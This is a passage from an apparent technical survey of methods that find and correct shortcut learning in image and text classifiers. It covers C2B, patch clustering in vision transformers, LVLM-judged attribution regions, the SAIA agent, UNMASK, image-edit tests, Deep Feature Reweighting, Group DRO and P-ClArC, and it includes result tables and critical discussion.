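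Guimard and colleagues tested C2B using existing annotations of CelebA and ImageNet. They counted a feature as a real bias if its presence changed accuracy on a class by more than 5 points. The table shows the percentage of these biases each method found and whether it got the direction right. The ImageNet figures are for a ResNet50 network. The rival method, Bias-to-Text, needs labelled images because it searches for common words in the captions of misclassified images.

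| Method | CelebA, right direction | CelebA, wrong direction | ImageNet, right direction | ImageNet, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2B with Bing | 12.3 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| C2B with CC12M | 10.8 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Bias-to-Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

C2B found more biases than its rival but still missed more than three quarters of them. On ImageNet, it got the direction right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Small samples may partly explain this. If a classifier were right 80% of the time regardless of the feature, its accuracy on two sets of 20 images would still differ by more than 5 points about 55% of the time. Retrieval also adds errors. When Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to search CelebA for combinations of facial features, only a little over 40% of the top results were correct.

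The annotations cover few features, so some of C2B's other findings may be real. Guimard and colleagues therefore had another vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, label real images with the proposed features, and checked whether these labels revealed the same biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement on CelebA was 0.22 to 0.25 for C2B and 0.10 for Bias-to-Text. C2B can suggest biases to investigate, but its scores are too unreliable to correct a classifier without further tests.

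### Naming patches inside the classifier

*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier's own activations, whereas C2B starts from guesses about what a classifier might use. The paper's method works on vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and can still classify it if some patches are missing.

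1. Divide held-out images into two clusters according to their activations in the last block of the network.
2. Take the 20 most typical images of each cluster and find the patches that differ most from the other cluster. The score of a patch $p$ is its average distance from all patches $q$ in the other cluster:

$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert$$

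Here $K$ is the network's internal summary of a patch. The software keeps the 200 highest-scoring patches per cluster.

3. Describe the patches. LLaVA writes a short caption for each one, and a language model condenses the captions into a one-sentence description of a possible shortcut.
4. Choose the cluster that contains the shortcut. A person can do this by reading the descriptions, or a formula can do it automatically.
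5. Remove matching patches from new images at prediction time, and retrain the last layer on images with these patches removed.

The formula in step 4 looks for a cluster dominated by one class, on which the classifier makes confident predictions that are right for this class and wrong for the other. It picks the cluster with the highest value of

$$h + e^{-b_d} + (1 - e^{-b_n}).$$

The first term, $h$, measures how close the cluster is to containing a single class. The Brier scores $b_d$ and $b_n$ are the average squared errors of the predicted probabilities for the dominant class and the other class. If the classifier misclassifies examples of the other class with 95% confidence, $b_n$ is about 0.90 and the last term is 0.59. If it classifies them correctly with 80% confidence, $b_n$ and the last term are both 0.04.

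Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on images of skin lesions with coloured bandages, knee X-rays with a letter marking the left or right leg, and pictures of boxes with Chinese watermarks. The table shows percent accuracy for the group that the shortcut should harm most, such as arthritic knees with a letter. The competing methods used group labels.

| Dataset | Original | Patches removed | Last layer also retrained | Best of three rivals |
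|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 66.3 |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| Boxes | 69.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 80.3 |

Each run took about two minutes or less on a laptop. The figures in the table are not always worst-group accuracy (WGA), because another group could become the worst after correction. This must have happened on the knee X-rays, where average group accuracy (AGA) was 81.0%, slightly below the figure in the table.

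Kuhn and colleagues used the formula to choose the cluster in all of these experiments, so the vision-language model did not contribute to these gains. A person therefore had to supply only class labels for the held-out images. However, the formula always chooses one of the two clusters, even if neither contains a shortcut.

The user study tested the descriptions instead. Fifty participants read a description of each dataset and three suggested shortcuts, each from a different language model, and chose the most likely one without seeing any images. They were right 91.2% of the time on average. Guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time, because often more than one suggestion was correct. But the study used only the cluster that contained the shortcut, and the researchers had checked that the suggestions included a correct answer. It therefore shows that people can recognise a good description,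 but it didn't test whether they would reject bad ones when no good one is offered.

Kuhn and colleagues still consider human supervision crucial because whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Chinese characters should not help a classifier recognise a box, but they could be useful evidence of where someone took a photograph.

### Applying a written description to every image

An expert can provide this information by writing down what each class looks like. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a large vision-language model to apply such descriptions to individual images:

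1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since these are likely to contain a shortcut. On knee X-rays, 56% of the selected images had the letter, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.
2. Compute an attribution map for each image and divide the areas that support the decision into seven regions.
3. Give the image, the regions and the expert's description of the class to GPT-4o. In this role, which Koebler and colleagues call the Critic, it describes what each region covers and whether that is relevant to the class.
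4. Use GPT-4o again as a Judge, which converts the Critic's text into a yes or no for each region.
5. Retrain the classifier with the penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced for responding to irrelevant regions. The Judge's verdicts replace the regions that an expert would have marked by hand.

The descriptions are short. The one for a malignant skin lesion lists asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a large diameter. The expert also gives the Judge a few examples of the Critic's answers with the right verdicts. But the Critic's prompts, printed in full in the supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, also identify bandages or the letters R and L as spurious and describe how to recognise them. In these experiments, a person had already found the shortcut and judged it spurious, and the vision-language model only had to locate it.

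The table compares the results with three other methods, averaged over seven runs. All values are percentages.

| Method | Knee, WGA | Knee, AGA | Skin, WGA | Skin, AGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 3.0 | 58.8 | 23.0 | 74.0 |
| Koebler and colleagues | 19.1 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 74.9 |
| Training on groups of equal size | 34.6 | 48.7 | 50.9 | 63.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 4.7 | 56.9 | 31.0 | 72.4 |
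| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | 2.6 | 57.1 | 17.7 | 68.7 |

The method raised WGA on both datasets without lowering AGA. Training on groups of equal size raised WGA further but made the classifier much worse overall. The corrected knee classifier was still wrong about four times out of five on its worst group, so it was far from usable.

On skin images, the Critic also rejected regions that contained no bandage if they lay outside the lesion. The correction could therefore cover shadows or reflections that nobody had listed as possible shortcuts. This suggests that describing the task feature can be more useful than naming shortcuts, at least when the task feature has a clear outline.

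### Agents that test their own suspects

The systems above follow a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent can choose its next experiment based on what it has found so far. An early example is MAIA (2024), which tests hypotheses about a vision model by generating and editing images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, SAIA, that also checks its conclusions. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the paper's comparison.

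A person gives SAIA access to a classifier and names a class, such as "teddy bear". The agent can retrieve the images with the highest scores, generate new images, edit existing ones and run the classifier on them. It might first conclude that the classifier relies on educational settings. Another copy of the language model then tests this by writing prompts for teddy bears inside and outside such settings, which an image generator turns into pictures. If the classifier's scores for the two sets do not differ enough, SAIA looks for a better explanation, such as a child playing with the bear. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

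Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers, each of which gave a lower score when a chosen feature was missing. They used GPT-4 to judge which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the dependence was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over those of rival methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

When a classifier required two features together, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach, SAIA identified both in four of five cases and MAIA in none. But when either feature was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An engineer who corrected only that feature could leave the other shortcut in place.

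SAIA's descriptions were also less accurate for unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors limited which hypotheses it tested. An agent may therefore be worst at finding the shortcuts that people would also find surprising.

The agent also found dependencies in widely used models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the classifier to decide whether such a dependency is a fault. *UNBOX* (2026) also describes what a classifier responds to, using only the classifier's output probabilities. One description revealed that a classifier recognised daisies by the vegetation behind them.

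### Judging counterfactual images

A vision-language model could also serve as the teacher in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). The teacher only has to decide whether the class in an altered image has really changed. In their 2026 work on faster counterfactuals, Bender and colleagues instead used an oracle as the teacher for some classifiers and the paper's first author for the railway cars.

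This approach would let an automatic teacher run with little computation and be easy to check, because it needs only one verdict per direction. The same verdict applies to every classifier built on the same image network. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, the teacher would give 10 verdicts instead of the 3,000 needed to judge each counterfactual separately.

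The teacher would need to see the images, though, because automatic names can mislead. Software named two of the railway directions "bin" and "travelling", but the image pairs showed that both changed the body of the car, which is a task feature. A language model that received only the names might well have rejected both directions.

It is less clear how well vision-language models learn from counterfactual examples. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses multimodal models as stand-ins for people in studies of explanations. In one task, the model is given examples with counterfactual versions and has to predict a new case, but each example is a set of five numerical features rather than an image.

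### Shortcuts without a name or a place

All these methods work best when a shortcut is an object that words can describe. Koebler and colleagues note that caption-based methods are poorly suited to gradual variations, such as slight differences in colour, and that captioning models may not recognise the relevant concepts in medical or industrial images. C2B would have particular trouble with the colour cast in Camelyon17, because even if the language model proposed "pinkish staining", the search engine would still have to find correctly labelled slides of cancerous and healthy tissue in that colour.

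A gradual shortcut is easier to handle if it occupies its own region of the image. Koebler and colleagues also tested digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade depended on the digit. The Critic only had to identify the square as separate from the digit, and the corrected classifier did almost as well as one trained with perfect masks. Follicle size has no separate region, so the highlighted area would probably be the follicle itself, which the Critic would correctly describe as relevant.

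Medical knowledge is another limit. On the knee X-rays, Koebler and colleagues did not expect or intend GPT-4o to judge which part of the knee mattered. It rejected the letter and accepted the rest. Most people could do the same without medical training, so this experiment does not show that the model could replace a radiologist. Experts may not be able to supply the missing knowledge through a better description either, because they often recognise patterns by intuition and struggle to put them into words.

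### Invented suspects

Language models can also name shortcuts that do not exist. Kuhn and colleagues also gave their three language models captions from the clusters without the known shortcut. They asked for the most significant possible shortcut and did not offer "none" as an answer. One model named skin textures as a possible shortcut for the skin images and "a repeated pattern of bones or shadowy shapes" for the knee X-rays. Removing skin texture or bones could easily destroy the task feature.

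The prompt probably encouraged these answers, but a better prompt may not completely solve the problem. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels that language models had produced. About 58% of the valid labels were recognised as valid by all 14 models, but only 2% of the invalid labels were recognised as invalid by all 14. All the models missed 26% of the invalid labels. The models were older and the task was different, but the result suggests that language models can too readily accept what they are given.

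### Judges with shortcuts of their own

A vision-language model can also depend on the feature it has to judge. CLIP learned from images with captions, and a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" usually does not mention the land behind the bird. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* that CLIP can therefore learn to associate the word "landbird" with land. When they used a large version of CLIP to classify Waterbirds without further training, its average accuracy was 88.6% but its WGA was only 27.6%.

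Ye and colleagues reduce the problem by trying several wordings for each image, such as "a photo of a waterbird". They select the wordings with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class scores. If one wording gives scores of 0.30 and 0.28 and another gives 0.31 and 0.22, they prefer the second because its gap is 0.09 rather than 0.02. This raised the large CLIP model's WGA on Waterbirds to 47.8%. However, a large gap means only that the wording separates the classes clearly, and it could still be separating them by their backgrounds.

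Models that generate text may inherit these associations because some, such as LLaVA, process images with CLIP's image encoder. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem directly in larger models. A judge is probably most likely to share a classifier's shortcut when the correlation exists in nature, because the judge's training images will contain it too. Web photographs often show waterbirds near water, but a model is unlikely to learn from them that a particular hospital's tag means a healthy knee.

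### Agreement with people and the effect of newer models

Koebler and colleagues showed GPT-4o's verdicts to 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging. They agreed with the model's choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. This is encouraging, but the participants were not recruited as medical experts, and the regions mostly showed visible objects such as bandages and letters.

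*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) compared newer models with two domain experts on a different task, judging whether each of 360 written responses corrected a false assumption. Cohen's kappa between GPT-5.4 and each expert was 0.84 and 0.86, about the same as between the two experts (0.86), while the kappa between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.96. Since the two models agreed with each other more than with the experts, asking both would have added little independent evidence.

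Most of the systems in this section used older models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Far stronger models were available by late 2026. Koebler and colleagues measured how much the choice of model mattered on the knee X-rays. Verdict accuracy in the table is the share of regions overlapping the letter that the model correctly called spurious.

| Critic and Judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in WGA |
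|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| Qwen3 | 46% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |

GPT-5 made no mistakes by this measure and cost half as much per token as GPT-4o. But the measure does not count parts of the knee that a model wrongly rejected. Newer models were also not always better, since Qwen3 did far worse than GPT-4o. WGA improved only modestly, reaching about 23% even with GPT-5, so on this task a better judge would probably not have helped much without a better way to correct the classifier.

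## Testing whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature

A language model can suggest a shortcut that does not exist, and a classifier may not rely on a feature even when it correlates strongly with the label in the training data. An engineer can test whether the classifier relies on a suspected feature by changing only that feature and checking whether the prediction changes. For example, if erasing the letter beside a knee in an X-ray, and changing nothing else, makes the classifier less confident that the knee is healthy, the classifier was using the letter.

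Comparing existing X-rays with and without the letter would give weaker evidence, because the two sets could also differ in other ways, such as the clinic they came from. Editing an X-ray avoids this problem only if the edit changes nothing except the letter.

### Writing suspects as rules

Edits are easiest to control in text, where software can replace single words and check the result. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a pipeline that finds, tests and corrects shortcuts in text classifiers. It needs ordinary class labels but no further human annotation. They applied it to two main tasks:

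- In natural language inference, the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral).
- In toxicity detection, it decides whether an online comment is toxic. A common shortcut is the mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people.

The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for each task. Earlier work had established which shortcuts these models learn in language inference, so the pipeline's findings could be checked against those shortcuts.

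GPT-4o reads a definition of the task and small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur in the examples but are not essential to the task, and writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "no", "never" or "can't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Software then merges rules that have similar descriptions and apply to mostly the same examples.

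### From correlation to reliance

The negation rule shows how the rest of the pipeline works. Software applies every rule to 5,000 training examples, split into a larger discovery set and a smaller validation set. A rule passes only if it is significantly associated with the same label in both sets, which guards against chance findings. The strength of the association is measured by the odds ratio. In the validation set, 53% of the pairs with a negation word were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, so the odds ratio was roughly

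$$\frac{0.53/0.47}{0.28/0.72} \approx 2.9.$$

A value of 1 means no association, and the pipeline requires at least 1.5. It also drops rules that are true for more than 90% of a label's examples, because such a pattern may be part of the label's definition. It then ranks the remaining rules by odds ratio, precision and coverage, and keeps the top ten.

Software next tests whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often for non-contradictory pairs that contain a negation word than for pairs without negation. All ten rules passed this check on both networks. The two groups of pairs could still differ in other ways, so the pipeline then edits the text.

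GPT-4o rewrites each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B decides the label of the new text without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted edit, the software records the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$$

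The pipeline confirms a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Removing negation from 421 pairs lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average, over three training runs. RoBERTa also relied on negation.

The table shows how many patterns remained after each step.

| Step | Language inference | Toxic comments |
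|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's proposals | 625 | 1,695 |
| Similar descriptions merged | 395 | 506 |
| Rules checked and repaired | 301 | 418 |
| Overlapping rules merged | 172 | 223 |
| Ten best after statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same sentence pairs, but BERT relied on three patterns that RoBERTa did not measurably use. Statistics about the data alone could not have shown this difference.

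### Accuracy before and after correction

The confirmed rules also supply group labels. Combining the negation rule with the three classes gives six groups, such as neutral pairs with a negation word. The pipeline draws equal numbers of examples from each rule's groups, pools them and retrains the classifier's last layer on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in percent, averaged over three training runs. The groups for this measure combine the class with negation for language inference, and with eight human-annotated identities for comments. The identity annotations were used only for scoring.

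| Task | Network | Before | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | BERT | 62.1 | 37.9 |
| Language inference | RoBERTa | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 59.0 | 71.8 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 55.7 | 72.1 |

Retraining the last layer worked well on comments, where BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%, but it made BERT much worse at language inference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's shortcuts in language inference are spread over all three classes in a way that a new last layer cannot correct.

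Another correction method did better with the same rules. It trains the network alongside a simple model that receives only the confirmed patterns, and gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. On HANS, a test set designed so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail, this raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. A correction can therefore fail even when the shortcut has been correctly identified.

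### How far to trust the text edits

A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. These are good rates for an automatic process, but an edit can satisfy the rule for removing a pattern and still keep the pattern's meaning. In one example, GPT-4o changed a claim that "no one knows" a style of temple to say that the style is "unknown", and also used the word "cannot". The negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the software counted the negation as removed. A classifier that responds to negation in general could still have used it, and the test would then understate how much the classifier relies on negation.

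Other edits may overstate the classifier's reliance on a pattern. GPT-4o usually removes all the confirmed patterns in a text at once, and the software attributes the whole change in probability to each of them. The temple edit, for example, removed four patterns. For comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time. BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer significant in this test, so nine patterns remained for correcting BERT.

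A rewrite can also make changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (2024) tested whether starting a text with a vowel affected its score from a reward model, a model that scores the answers of language models. Rewriting one text to start with a consonant raised its score from −7.6 to −5.6, but the rewrite had also corrected typos. When a language model rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which are equally free of errors, gives an effect of 0 instead of 2. UNMASK compares each edit with the original, so it cannot separate the pattern's effect from that of a general clean-up.

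Negative results must also be interpreted carefully. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, was an "always" or "every" in the premise with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the edit test on both networks, but removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did. The pattern is rare, so there were only 27 pairs to test, and the result was not significant ($p = 0.11$). Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They still think the networks probably ignore the pattern, though the evidence is far from conclusive.

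### Why images are harder to edit

Checking that a feature is gone from an image is usually less reliable than checking that a word is gone from a sentence, which code can confirm. The simplest image edit is to paste in the suspected feature. Pahde and colleagues cut band-aids out of some skin images and pasted them onto others, which lowered one network's accuracy from 80.1% to 71.5%. For another version of the network, they had planted a text in the training data as a shortcut, and inserting that text lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 19.1%. They caution that a pasted object may cover part of the lesion, so some of the drop could come from missing information. An engineer could estimate how much by pasting a neutral patch of the same size in the same place.

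Removing an object from an image leaves a gap, and filling it with black pixels can itself push a network towards unrelated classes. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this missingness bias. In an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after square regions of the picture were removed. Its training data probably contained no such images. A vision transformer can omit the removed patches from its input, which greatly reduces the problem.

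A generative model can fill the gap realistically, but it has learned correlations of its own. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a classifier recognised a collapsed lung or only the chest drain, which required X-rays with the drain but without the collapsed lung. An existing editor told to remove the collapsed lung could also remove the drain, because the two usually occur together. RadEdit's editor uses one mask for the area to change and another for the area to keep. When this editor removed the collapsed lung but kept the drain, the classifier still reported a collapsed lung, so it was relying on the drain.

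The masks work only if the two features occupy mostly separate areas. They would not help with follicles, because software cannot enlarge a follicle without enlarging its cells or adding more of them. It would then be unclear whether the classifier had responded to the follicle's size or to the change in its cells.

Engineers can check whether the editor itself shifts the classifier's scores by having the editor reproduce an image without changes. *PRISM* (2025) did this with chest X-rays and found that the scores barely moved. This check does not show whether a real edit changed only what it should. For medical images, judging that may take an expert. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces a tool for adding signs of disease to chest X-rays, notes that radiologists had not reviewed several earlier editors.

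### Measuring how often image edits fail

Alavi (2026) measured these errors in *Peel, Don't Whack*, using datasets where the true features were known. The datasets included Waterbirds, a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, and UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. A generative editor received instructions such as "change the background". A vision-language model then accepted or rejected each result based on whether the main object seemed unchanged and the edit seemed successful.

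Alavi compared an editor that could alter the whole image with one that repainted only the area outside the object. Each processed 200 images per dataset. The table shows the percentage of accepted edits that damaged the object and the percentage that made the intended change.

| Dataset | Whole image, object damaged | Whole image, change made | Object protected, object damaged | Object protected, change made |
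|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 38.5 | 41.5 | 0 | 45.8 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 30.0 | 0 | 53.4 |
| UrbanCars | 81.4 | 41.9 | 0 | 78.5 |

Protecting the object kept the edits from damaging it, but many accepted edits still did not make the intended change. The editors almost never managed to add or remove a watermark. In a later test, where software wrote the instructions, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the true type of background. These figures are a lower bound on the success rate because some instructions were for other changes, such as adding a sailboat.

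Edits that fail to change the suspected feature make the average drop in the classifier's score smaller. If changing the background would lower the score by 8 units but only one accepted edit in five really changes the background, the average drop is 1.6, which may not look like evidence of a shortcut. The test still confirmed the background as a shortcut on all three datasets because the classifiers relied on it so heavily.

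### Placebo edits and hidden shortcuts

Small changes in the score are hard to interpret because irrelevant edits cause them too. Alavi replaced backgrounds with others of the same type, for example one lake with another. These placebo edits should not matter to a classifier that only distinguishes land from water, but the test wrongly found that 10 of 30 did. The test used the images on which the classifier was most or least confident, and almost any large edit makes those scores less extreme.

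The original test compared each edit only with slight changes to the pixels. When Alavi required a real edit to have a larger effect than a placebo, the false confirmations disappeared and all the first-round confirmations remained. Alavi added this requirement after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new data. But the reasoning applies to any intervention test. A placebo also requires no expert once the software can recognise edits of the same type.

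Measuring a classifier's scores can reveal shortcuts that a test misses if it checks only final answers. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its score for "cat" if the task feature points to a cat, and 2 for each of four shortcuts that point to a cat. Features that point to a dog subtract the same amounts. If everything points to a cat, the score is 9. Reversing one shortcut lowers it to 5, so the answer is still "cat" and a test that checks only answers misses the shortcut. Alavi saw this happen with eight planted shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. In three of five training runs, no single edit changed enough answers to reveal a shortcut, whereas measuring the scores revealed all eight.

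### Reliance is not illegitimacy

Even a perfect edit shows only that the classifier uses a feature, not whether that feature is a shortcut, because a good classifier's prediction should also change when someone edits the task feature. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, Alavi's test flagged the background and the watermark, but also an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class. To exclude this edit, the method needed an audit of whether the correct label had stayed the same. The label had changed in all 50 of the edits checked. Without the audit, the corrected classifier's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

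An audit can also reject a real shortcut. On CelebA, software proposed gender as a shortcut for hair colour, and the test confirmed it. The automatic judges then flagged 11 of 33 gender edits for changing the hair colour or the person's identity, so the method discarded gender as a suspected shortcut.

In UNMASK, GPT-4o judges which patterns are irrelevant to the task at the start. The last of six requirements in its instructions is that a pattern "should not be essential for task correctness". GPT-4o applies this requirement using its general knowledge and a task definition that a person has to supply. No later step checks this judgment. The 90% limit on a rule's coverage is only a rough substitute for such a check, and one word-overlap rule fell just under the limit, at 88.5%.

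Requiring edits to keep the correct label offers some protection, because it excludes features whose removal would change the label. But a feature can be valid evidence without being necessary. An insult can make a comment toxic, for example, but if the comment also contains a threat, it remains toxic when the insult is removed. GPT-4o proposed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious pattern, and the edit test confirmed them with the largest effect of all ten, a drop of about 67 points for BERT. The insults then helped define the groups for correction, even though most people would probably want a toxicity classifier to pay attention to them.

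Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the pipeline on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-4o's surviving suspects were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which are plainly relevant to the task. The edit test confirmed none of the 13 suspects it could examine. A likely explanation is that the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words, which the classifier could also read. Ravuru and Srivastava instead take the result as a sign that the test filters out valid features, but this is less likely because a valid feature should normally affect the prediction. If the test rejected these words only because they were replaceable, it can't be relied on to keep other valid features from being confirmed as shortcuts.

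Medical images raise the same difficulty. Pahde and colleagues note that a dermatologist's ink marks on the skin have medical meaning but do not cause the disease, so someone must decide whether a classifier may use them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) automates that decision with software that outlines the parts of an image, but warns that errors in the outlines could make the method misclassify a feature.

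### Shortcuts that nobody proposes

An intervention test can check only features that have already been proposed. For toxic comments, GPT-4o's final patterns covered six of the eight annotated identities but missed "male" and "female". For language inference, Ravuru and Srivastava also replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. It proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten final patterns, but its own final ten left out two that combined words from both sentences.

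The rules are also limited because a line of code can count words or compare lengths but cannot reliably recognise a topic or a writing style. A rule for images could easily measure the average colour of a slide, but it would need a trained detector to find a band-aid.

In another dataset of instructions with preferred and rejected answers, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data contained no surface patterns or only patterns their rules could not express.

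## Correcting the classifier with automatically made group labels

Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline confirmed that BERT relied on negation, but retraining the last layer on the resulting groups made BERT worse at language inference. A correction can therefore fail even with good group labels. Some labels made by software are also wrong, and how much harm they do depends on how the correction method uses them. Other methods infer the groups from the classifier's mistakes, so nobody has to name the shortcut.

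### Deep Feature Reweighting

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the task feature too but gives it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) to correct such networks in two steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the usual way, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set $B$ in which every group has the same size. The other layers stay as they are.

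The second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(W\mathbf{a}(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbf{a}(x)$ are the activations that enter the last layer, $W$ contains the new weights and $\ell$ is the loss. The last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. In a balanced set the shortcut alone does not predict the label, so putting weight on it no longer pays.

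Two experiments in the same paper support the idea. In the first, networks trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of about 94% once the researchers removed the backgrounds from the test images. In the second, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top, which was the shortcut, and a more complicated picture below, which decided the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the lower pictures almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, this still worked for coats and dresses but not for cars and trucks.

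DFR cannot recover a feature that is missing from the last layer's input. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They instead retrain the classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved WGA on several benchmarks.

The balanced set causes difficulties too, because its groups can be no larger than the smallest group available and its images should be new to the network. Images the network has memorised are little help in finding which features work on other images. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) avoids this by training the network on one part of the training data and the last layer on the rest. But with eight minority images per class, each part might get only four.

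### Group DRO

Instead of the average loss over all images, Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\max_g L_g, \qquad L_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give every group a weight $q_g$ and increase the weights of groups with a high loss. In simplified form, each step multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the network to lower $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, the two majority groups have a loss of 0.1 and the two minority groups a loss of 2.1. With $\eta = 0.5$, one step changes the majority weights to 0.13 and the minority weights to 0.37.

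The method fails when the network memorises its training images, because every group's loss is then close to zero and no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives WGA in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
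| Ordinary settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Limiting memorisation made standard training worse, because a network that can't fit every image gets the rare ones wrong first. Group DRO, however, needs this limit to work well.

The classifier also tends to do worse on new images from small groups than on their training images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images but only 0.05 for a group of 392. The change raised WGA on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but when $C$ was too large, the classifier improved on small groups and got worse on large ones.

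A simpler alternative, sampling all groups equally often, was only slightly worse than Group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for language inference, its WGA was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

### P-ClArC

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that correct a network through its internal activations. The projective version, P-ClArC, first estimates the shortcut's concept direction $\mathbf{v}$, scaled to length 1, from images of one class with and without the shortcut. It then inserts an extra layer that replaces the activations $\mathbf{a}$ of every image with

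$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{z}),$$

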